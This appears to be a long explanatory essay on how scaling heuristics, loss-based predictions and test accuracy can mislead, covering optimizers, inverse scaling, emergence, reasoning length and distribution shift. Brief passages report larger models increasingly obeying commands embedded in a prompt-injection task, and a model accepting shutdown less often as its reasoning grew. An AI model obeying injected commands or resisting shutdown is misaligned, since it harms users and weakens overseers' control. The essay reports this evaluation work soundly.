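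Benchmark scores were less consistent. On the 72-billion model, Muon averaged 63.5 on coding and AdamW 59.0, but AdamW scored higher in mathematics, 84.0 to 80.8. Khona and colleagues don't give a speedup factor, so we can't tell from their results whether Muon's speedup is 1.1 or 1.4 times. The results are evidence against the idea that Muon falls behind AdamW at around 7 billion parameters. But the smallest batch in the main comparisons was 25 million tokens, about 200 times what Qiu and colleagues used, and large batches favour Muon. Khona and colleagues also set Muon's learning rate by matching the size of its updates to AdamW's, instead of tuning it separately. Qiu and colleagues consider this an incorrect way to scale Muon, so the comparisons may understate Muon's advantage.

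The same experiments exposed a fault in the standard implementation of SOAP that smaller ones had hidden. To save time, the implementation recalculates SOAP's axes only every ten steps or so, and leaves out the current gradient when it does. This made the loss oscillate early in training on a model with 621 million parameters and large batches, but training recovered. On the dense model with 8 billion parameters, training diverged. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by recalculating the axes at every step and including the current gradient, after which SOAP matched Muon. If they had stopped at the first large run, they would have concluded that SOAP doesn't scale.

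One experiment could directly test Wen and colleagues' account against Qiu and colleagues'. The version needing the least compute would repeat the 1.2-billion-parameter Muon runs with the original data and batch size, but with Qiu and colleagues' rules for the learning rate and decay. If Muon's advantage rose from 1.1 to about 1.4, that would show that the original learning rate and decay had caused the decline. If it stayed at 1.1, the remaining possible causes would be the data, the batch size and the number of tokens per parameter. The number of tokens matters because Qiu and colleagues used only 20 per parameter, and in Eschenhagen and colleagues' runs at 320 million parameters, training on eight times as much text cut the perplexity gap between AdamW and Muon from 2.1 to 0.3.

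A more convincing test would train models of 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens. At that scale, one account predicts no advantage for Muon, while the other predicts a 1.4-fold advantage if its trend continues. Each run would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so testing four learning rates for each optimizer would take about as much compute as one run of NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter model.

The best amount of training text may depend on the optimizer. Qiu and colleagues found that the best ratio on their data was 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon. A comparison at 20 tokens per parameter is therefore above the optimum for both, and slightly further from Muon's than from Adam's.

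### A crossover without an explanation

Optimizer rankings may change with scale only because of poor settings, but Xiao found a reversal that nobody has explained. Xiao took a standard language model with a well-tuned formula for the learning rate, widened its layers and changed their activation function (the nonlinear step between layers), quadrupled the weight decay, and added gradient normalization, which divides each gradient by its root-mean-square size before passing it to AdamW. AdamW already cancels any constant rescaling of the gradient, so normalization matters only because it stops a step with unusually large gradients from dominating AdamW's running averages.

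In small experiments, the modified version had a lower loss and was less sensitive to the learning rate. As Xiao scaled both versions up, training on 20 tokens per parameter, the advantage shrank and then reversed at 200 to 300 exaFLOP, which corresponds to about 1.5 billion parameters.

Fitting both curves in advance would not have given enough warning. Xiao fitted a power law with a floor to five runs of each version, the largest of which used 40 exaFLOP. The fitted curves crossed at 4,000 to 5,000 exaFLOP, roughly 20 times the compute at which the real ones did. A team that trusted the fit would have chosen the worse version for a run of 1,000 exaFLOP. The modified version's loss departed from its fitted curve at about 300 exaFLOP, less than ten times the compute of the largest fitted run, and the original's did so at about 1,000. Xiao notes that OpenAI reported accurate predictions for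 GPT-4 from runs with a thousandth of the compute or less, but did not explain how it made them. Predicting one method's loss is also less sensitive to small errors in the fit than predicting where two curves cross.

Xiao can't say whether gradient normalization is harmful at scale or just needs a different learning-rate formula. The extra weight decay could also be the cause, since strong decay can help short runs on fresh text and hurt longer ones. Semenov and colleagues found that with AdamW, a decay of 0.5 beat the usual 0.1 at every training length except the longest. To find the cause, someone would have to test each of the three changes separately at larger scale.

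### How much tuning small models need

Small models take little compute to train, so researchers often assume that a few hyperparameter settings at each size are enough for a comparison. Lourie and colleagues tested this by fitting scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checking them on models of up to 268 million. At each size, they drew settings at random and kept the best run. They also measured the share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. This share rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The chances in the last two columns are calculated from these shares.

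| Settings tried per size | Scaling law | Chance of a near-best setting, 4 million parameters | Chance of a near-best setting, 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | not visible | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | not visible | 73% | over 99% |
| 64 | visible but imprecise | over 99% | over 99% |
| 256 | accurate | over 99% | over 99% |

A researcher who tried four settings would usually find a good one for the larger model but not for the smaller. The small model would then look worse than it is, which would distort the slope of any curve fitted to the results. Even 64 settings are not enough for an accurate scaling law, because 0.1 bits per character is a loose standard. If a token averages four or five characters, this is about 0.3 nats per token, ten times the difference in loss between the two accounts of Muon.

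These results support searching thoroughly at small sizes and less at large ones, the reverse of common practice. If text grows in proportion to parameters, trying 256 settings at each of the four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters takes about a third as much compute as a single run at 1 billion.

They also suggest that a method can win small experiments without being better, simply by tolerating poor settings. This tolerance helps most where good settings are rare, so the method loses its advantage as models grow and become easier to tune. Xiao's modified version was less sensitive to the learning rate at small scale, which may explain part of its early lead.

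### Where to put normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues applied their approach to the old question of where to put normalization layers in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. These layers rescale vectors to a standard size to keep training stable. Each transformer block calculates a change and adds it to a running vector. The original 2017 design, called post-norm, normalizes the running vector after each addition. Pre-norm, proposed a year later, normalizes only the copy that enters each block. A 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plenty of data. Researchers only settled on pre-norm in 2020, after a theoretical analysis of its gradients.

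Lourie and colleagues asked whether small experiments could have given the answer sooner. They trained post-norm models with 511 hyperparameter settings at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million, and pre-norm models with 128 settings at each size. In total, this took as much compute as a handful of runs at 1 billion parameters. They fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. Pre-norm scaled better over this range. It was also much easier to tune, and its good settings became common faster than post-norm's as the models grew.

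Extrapolation gave a less certain answer. When Lourie and colleagues fitted a separate floor (the constant E in the scaling law) for each architecture, the curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, at scales beyond their tests. When they required a common floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. A common floor makes sense if both architectures could in principle become ideal predictors. But they already knew which design had won when they interpreted these results. A team in 2018 could have trusted the separate floors and kept working on post-norm.

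### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Rankings can also change with the amount of data. Xiao's example is the vision transformer, which excels at large scale but may look unimpressive on small datasets. Its main rival, the convolutional network, slides small filters across an image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer, so it has to learn most of this from examples.

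When images are scarce, a convolutional network's built-in assumptions act like regularization, and it usually performs better than a vision transformer. With enough images, a vision transformer can learn the same regularities, along with relations between distant parts of an image that small filters capture only after many layers. The vision transformer can then perform better, because the built-in assumptions help the convolutional network less and constrain it more. Better tuning on a small dataset would not reveal this, because the convolutional network may really be better at that scale.

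## Expecting lower loss or longer reasoning to improve every task

Most of the comparisons so far have used loss to decide which model size, optimizer or learning rate is best. But people want language models to perform downstream tasks, such as answering questions, writing code and doing arithmetic. Researchers rely on another heuristic to predict performance on these tasks from loss. They assume that if loss falls smoothly as models grow, errors on downstream tasks will too.

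Lower loss may not improve every task, partly because loss is an average over every token in a large body of text. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and a larger model raises the probability of the correct token there from 1% to 99%. The average loss falls by ln(99)/10,000, or about 0.0005 nats. When Wen and colleagues tuned their optimizers, they ignored any improvement smaller than 0.003. A model could therefore gain or lose a skill without anyone noticing a change in its loss.

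### How often task scores follow loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the heuristic holds. They re-examined results that Gadre and colleagues had published for models trained on several collections of web text and tested on 46 tasks. In the best case, the score y on a task follows

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where x is the validation loss and a, b and c are fitted constants. A researcher can then fit the curve to small models and extrapolate to a large one. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed such a curve closely.

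The other 28 tasks were irregular. On some, scores got worse as loss improved, which is called inverse scaling, and on others they changed direction partway. Some tasks were so noisy that the trend was hard to use, and some had no visible trend. The rest showed breakthroughs, where scores stayed low and then rose steeply along an S-shaped curve. Scores from small models on the flat part of the curve give little indication of where the steep part begins.

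The 39% depends on how researchers train and test their models. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results on ten of the tasks with those of Magnusson and colleagues, who had used some of the same training text but different architectures and test formats. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the trend changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results, which came from a version with fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in Magnusson and colleagues'. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in Gadre and colleagues' results, because the losses of Magnusson and colleagues' models were too close together. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look regular with a different test format or a wider range of models.

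### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. The organizers tested the 99 submissions on models trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. They kept some of these models private so that entrants couldn't just collect questions that happened to fool the public ones. In every winning task, human workers agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the sampled questions. This check was necessary because better models would also score worse on a test that marked wrong answers as correct. Lourie, Hu and Cho had to leave out one task, SIQA, because the testing software contained this error.

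In Memo Trap, one of eleven tasks that won third prizes, the model has to end a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to choose "fonder". They had learned the familiar phrase better, which lowers loss on ordinary text but gives the wrong answer here. Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* describes a similar result by James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen. Models had trouble predicting plausible endings for sentences that began with "few", such as "few squirrels gather", and larger models did worse. Michaelov suspects that larger models learn a stronger link between squirrels and nuts, which outweighs the word "few".

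Another winning task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt includes ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The final question describes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, which the person happens to win. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so taking it was a mistake. Small models guessed at random. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or more did worse than chance, because they had become good enough to pick up the pattern in the examples and judged the bet by its outcome. This shortcut is like the one in the experiment with stars and moons, except that the model picks it up from the prompt instead of its training data.

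McKenzie and colleagues propose two further causes. Models may imitate common mistakes in their training text, or do an easier task that resembles the one in the prompt. The evidence for imitation is weak because only one winning task supports it. That task tests a rule of logic, and the correct answer to every question is "Yes". Most small models scored near 100% and most large ones near 0%, so the whole result could be due to small models favouring "Yes" and large ones favouring "No".

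The easier task is called a distractor. When asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, a small model picks between "dog" and "pigeon" at random. A medium-sized model can identify a beagle as a dog but doesn't process the negation, so it answers "dog". A model that also handled the negation would answer correctly, so accuracy should fall below chance and then recover as model size increases, forming a U shape.

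*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found such recoveries in Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six of the eleven tasks, rose throughout on one, and still got worse on four. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of those six, including Memo Trap, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4 later judged the bets in Hindsight Neglect correctly but did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model.

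An improving trend can also reverse. In the Prompt Injection task, a model has to repeat or capitalize sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOP as models learned to copy the pattern, then declined as they became more likely to obey the commands. A developer who tested only models below 10^21 FLOP would have expected larger ones to be safer.

### Sudden gains and the choice of metric

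*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

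Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
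| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

As per-token accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the model makes three fewer errors per answer, but its score rises by only 11 points. From 0.80 to 0.95, it makes 1.5 fewer errors per answer, and its score rises by 49 points. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true score of 0.1% will usually get none of 100 questions right and appear to lack the ability completely.

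Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this account on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they required four- or five-digit answers to be entirely correct, accuracy jumped with model size. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models were above chance. In BIG-bench, over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability.

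Their explanation accounts for much of the sharpness, but a sharp gain can still matter in practice. Someone who needs a correct sum has little use for an answer with nine correct digits out of ten. But a researcher who measures per-token accuracy may be able to predict the jump, though only roughly, because errors within an answer aren't independent, as the paper concedes. If answers are ten tokens long and per-token accuracy is 0.90, the share of fully correct answers could be anything from 0%, if every answer has one wrong token, to 90%, if all the errors fall in a tenth of the answers.

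Some jumps remain under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese-language C-Eval, began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. The threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer, or with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. Switching to the Brier score did remove the jumps that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had examined in Google's LaMDA models.

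Chance differences between training runs can also produce a sudden jump in performance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied small models trained on addition and tested on longer numbers. Models trained with different random seeds split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, even when the researchers scored each answer by its highest token loss, a continuous measure. If the share of successful seeds rises gradually with model size, a researcher who trains only one model at each size may still see a sudden jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all.

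*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to another reason, which is that the scores also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the three wrong ones 0.25, 0.23 and 0.22. It gets the point because the correct option is the most probable. If a larger model gives the correct option 0.35 but one of the wrong ones 0.40, it gets no point, even though its loss on the correct answer is lower. To predict the score, a researcher would have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale.

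### Equal loss on the same data

Loss is a much better guide when the models being compared have learned from the same text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied over 6,000 saved copies of models at different stages of training. They measured each copy's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to downstream questions. The two were related by

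$$L_{\text{task}} = K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

where the two E terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size, optimizer settings or context length (how much text it can take in at once) left the curve almost unchanged. So did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially.

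Their results for two Llama models with 417 million parameters show why. One was trained on C4, a general collection of web pages, and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages. Both had an average loss of 3.58 across five kinds of text. But on five downstream tests, the FineWeb-Edu model had an average loss of 4.04 and the C4 model 4.78.

Most of that gap came from MMLU's exam questions, where the losses were 2.24 and 5.33. On two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA, the C4 model was slightly better. The two models had learned different things, but this didn't show in the average loss because the FineWeb-Edu model's advantage on educational text offset its disadvantage on ordinary web pages.

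For the same reason, the choice of validation text can change which training data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a collection that also includes code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured loss on code. This is probably because RedPajama models reach a low loss on code before they are good at conversation, while a C4 model has to be stronger overall to reach the same loss.

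In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues use the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the link between loss and ability when the training data is fixed. They relied on it when they used loss to compare pre-norm with post-norm. It also supports using loss to compare learning rates and optimizers, as long as every model trains on the same text, but it doesn't support using loss to choose the training data.

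Even on fixed data, the correspondence between loss on general text and loss on downstream tests is approximate. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba had a slightly higher loss than Llama on general text (3.63 against 3.58) but a lower one on the downstream tests (3.88 against 4.04). Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite a study in which adding layers during training changed the relation between loss and downstream accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that models grown this way need less compute to reach a given loss, but that saving may not bring an equal gain on tasks. The correspondence also concerns the loss on correct answers rather than accuracy. On one difficult science test, a Mamba model's task loss followed the curve closely while its accuracy never rose above chance.

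### Longer reasoning

Since about 2024, developers have also improved models by letting them reason longer before answering, which increases test-time compute, the compute used to produce an answer. The corresponding heuristic is that more reasoning gives better answers.

Wei and colleagues had seen early evidence for it on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. When they added one solved example to the prompt, with its reasoning written out, PaLM models with at least 8 billion parameters improved on almost every task. On the logic task with the answer "Yes", models of every size reached nearly perfect accuracy. On four other tasks, accuracy now rose steadily with model size, although on one of them this was partly because the smaller models did worse than before.

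Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning hurts performance. They tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in two ways. In the controlled version, they told each model how much to reason. In the natural version, they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest.

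One task was to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant statements about probability. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distraction was snippets of computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed steady in the controlled version with probability statements and improved with longer reasoning when the distraction was code.

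Models also applied memorized solutions to questions that only looked familiar. One prompt described the birthday paradox, which is about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and then asked how many rooms there were. Some models tried to solve the paradox instead. Adding irrelevant statements tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize.

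In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Giving the model 8 or 16 examples of students with known grades largely fixed this.

The natural version produced the largest declines, but they are harder to interpret. With five distractions in the counting task, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. All nine models also tended to do worse in their longer answers to logic puzzles. But a model that makes a mistake may get stuck and keep reasoning, in which case the error causes the length. Gema and colleagues found more second-guessing in the longest answers, which is consistent with length causing errors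 or errors causing length. In the controlled version, where the researchers set the amount of reasoning, R1's decline on the counting task disappeared and the results on the puzzles were mixed. The evidence that longer reasoning itself does harm is therefore strongest for Claude Opus 4 on the counting task, where its accuracy fell in both versions.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. As reasoning grew longer, accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests and fell little on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. All nine models came out in the first half of 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

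The researchers also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted in 60% of its answers with little reasoning but only 47% with the most, while o3's rate rose from 72% to 76%. Most of their other safety tests showed no clear trend. A safety test run at one reasoning length may therefore give misleading results for a model that people use at another.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 115 of 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks, or about 8%. The share ranged from 3.9% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU to 11.3% on BoolQ. With so many problems, some reversals would occur by chance. The paper also reports that requiring brief answers can reverse the ranking of models, so a comparison of model sizes may depend on how much the models write.

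Whether longer reasoning helps also depends on how a model learned to reason. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound recordings. Without special training, accuracy fell sharply as reasoning grew longer. Standard reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, prevented the drop but brought no clear benefit from longer reasoning. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, reached with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

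## Trusting test accuracy after the data change

Benchmark scores, like loss, describe how a model performs on data similar to the test data. The rule of thumb is to choose the model with the best accuracy on held-out data and to expect about the same accuracy in use. The rule is sound when the held-out cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. An accuracy of 90% measured on 10,000 such cases has a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way. After a distribution shift, the model that did best on the test may no longer be the best, and even if it is, its accuracy may be much lower than expected.

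### A shortcut that wins on validation data

Suppose a task has two equally common labels and two features that each predict the label. The first is a causal feature, connected to whatever makes the label true, and is right 85% of the time everywhere. The second is a shortcut that is right 95% of the time in the training data but only 50% of the time in use. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a standard experimental set-up of this kind, in which a misleading attribute agrees with the label at a chosen rate during training.

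| The model relies on | Validation accuracy | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| the causal feature | 85% | 85% |
| the shortcut | 95% | 50% |

The validation data come from the same source as the training data, so the shortcut scores better on them too, and a larger validation set only makes the wrong choice more certain. Giving the model both features doesn't help. If the features err independently, the shortcut is right in 77% of the training cases where they disagree. A model that weighs the features correctly for its training data therefore follows the shortcut whenever they disagree, and has the same accuracy of 95% before the change and 50% after it.

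A model may also follow the shortcut in only a fraction q of cases and the causal feature in the rest. Its accuracy is then 85 + 10q percent in validation and 85 − 35q percent in use, so it loses 3.5 points in use for each point it gains in validation. But if the shortcut were still right 90% of the time in use, accuracy there would be 85 + 5q percent, and the model with the highest validation accuracy would also be the most accurate in use. Validation overestimates accuracy in use if the shortcut becomes at all less reliable, but it favors the wrong model only if the shortcut becomes less reliable than the causal feature.

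### The domain-adaptation bound

Theory can limit how far accuracy moves. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the general form of the classical guarantees as

$$|\mathrm{acc}_{D}(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

where D is the training distribution, D′ is the distribution in use, and d is a distance between them. One such distance is total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. In the example it is 0.45, because the shortcut's chance of being right falls from 95% to 50%. The bound therefore puts the shortcut model's accuracy in use at 50% or more, which is exactly what it gets. It puts the causal model's at 40% or more, when the true figure is 85%.

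Shai Ben-David and colleagues measured the distance through the classifiers themselves. In the standard form of their bound, from 2010, any classifier h in a set H satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(h) \le \mathrm{err}_{D}(h) + \Delta + \lambda$$

The first term is the error on new cases from the training distribution. Δ is the most the shift changes how often any two classifiers in H disagree. λ is the lowest sum of errors on D and D′ that any single classifier in H achieves.

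To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with that lowest total. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most Δ more often in use than on the training distribution, and on the training distribution they disagree only where one of them is wrong. The bound is therefore the sum of h's error on the training distribution, h*'s errors on the training distribution and in use, and Δ.

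If H contains only the two models in the example, the terms are:

| Term | Shortcut model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the training distribution | 5% | 15% |
| Δ | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| λ | 30% | 30% |
| Bound on the error in use | 66.5% | 76.5% |
| Actual error in use | 50% | 15% |

Δ is 31.5% because the models disagree on 18.5% of cases in training and 50% in use. λ is the causal model's 15% error counted twice. Since Δ and λ are the same for every model in H, ranking models by the bound always gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary test error, and here that order is wrong.

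A researcher can estimate the first term from held-out data and Δ from unlabelled inputs, because checking whether two classifiers disagree doesn't require labels. But λ requires labels from the new distribution. Suppose the 85% feature had fallen to 50% in use and the 95% feature had stayed reliable. The two classifiers would again disagree on half the cases, and the unlabelled data would look the same, but λ would be 10% and the 95% feature would be the right choice. Inputs alone can't distinguish these two situations, so the researcher needs either labels or knowledge of which feature is causal.

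### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested the rule on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of these, 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network at Indiana University. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

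They trained a standard image network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both. They set aside 20% of patients at these two systems for testing and kept all the Indiana images as an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both combined | Indiana test |
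|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

By the usual rule, a developer with data from both systems would report 0.931. Yet the same model scored only 0.733 on NIH images and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images, about the same as the models trained at one site. The combined score was higher because it included comparisons between the hospitals. Nearly three quarters of the pairs in the combined test set compare a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia to an NIH image without it, and a model can rank those correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

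A network trained to recognize which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its source without the token.

Zech and colleagues tested whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the problem by building five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two systems varied.

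| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Test on the same two systems | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When hospital identity was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the model did better on the internal test but worse on the Indiana test. The balanced group had the lowest internal score and the highest Indiana score.

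The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, and the intervals for the five groups overlap. In the original data, the model trained on both systems also had the highest AUC in Indiana, so choosing it would have been reasonable, even though its AUC there was below 0.931. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the model correctly identified 71% of the healthy images in the internal test and 23% in Indiana. Labelling may explain some of the gap, since the Mount Sinai labels counted cases in which a radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

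Building a separate model for each hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could distinguish their images every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the scanner type as a shortcut for predicting it. Data from a single institution can also change over time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report an AUC of 0.76 for a COVID-19 classifier on its original data and 0.67 on a set from the same institution that ran almost a year longer.

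### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Sometimes the right rule and the wrong one have the same test accuracy. In the stars and moons example, the location rule and the shape rule would have scored the same on a test with similar pictures. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) used the term underspecification for cases like this, where training and testing don't determine which of several equally accurate models a team gets.

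Camelyon17, a benchmark of tissue samples from several hospitals, shows how large the differences can be. A model must decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. Staining and imaging methods vary between hospitals, and the final test uses a hospital that supplied no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

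Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) note in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that changing only the random seed can produce a wide range of accuracies on this benchmark. They also cite a study in which BERT models trained with different seeds scored about the same on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, but varied widely on a test designed to defeat shortcuts. A team that trains one model and checks its test accuracy has in effect drawn that model at random from this range. To narrow the range, the team needs information the original data lack, such as training data from more hospitals or an architecture that can't use the unwanted feature.

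### Accuracy on the line

In many other cases, choosing by test accuracy has worked well. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2, a new test set for ImageNet, following the original collection process closely. Small differences in the process still lowered accuracy substantially, but the order of the models hardly changed. When Miller and colleagues plotted the accuracy of 219 models on the new test set against their accuracy on the original, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation.

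They tested more than 3,000 trained models in all and found similar lines on several other shifts, including satellite images taken in later years and animal photographs from cameras at new sites. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as modern networks. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the number of training examples moved a model along the line but not off it. They call the pattern "accuracy on the line".

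The lines are straight only after a transformation. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The plots show Φ⁻¹ of each accuracy, which turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with two round clouds of points in d dimensions, one for each label, centred at μ and −μ with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). Suppose the shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres apart by an amount β in a random direction u. Then

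$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot u$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero and the relationship is nearly linear. With α/γ = 0.7, one model's accuracy falls from 97.7% to 91.9% and another's from 84.1% to 75.8%, so the first model still ranks higher.

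The argument depends on u being unrelated to the classifier. When a model relies on a shortcut that fails, the data change in the direction of its weights. The last term is then large, and its size depends on how much the model relies on the shortcut.

Test accuracy can also lead to the right choice of model but a badly wrong forecast of its performance when medical practice changes over time. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) compared a neural network with a simple regression at predicting deaths in intensive care. The network's AUC fell from 0.954 on its training data to 0.760 on later patients, while the regression's rose from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas judges the regression better because it was more stable, but the network still predicted better after the shift. Part of the network's drop is also ordinary overfitting, because the 0.954 was measured on training data.

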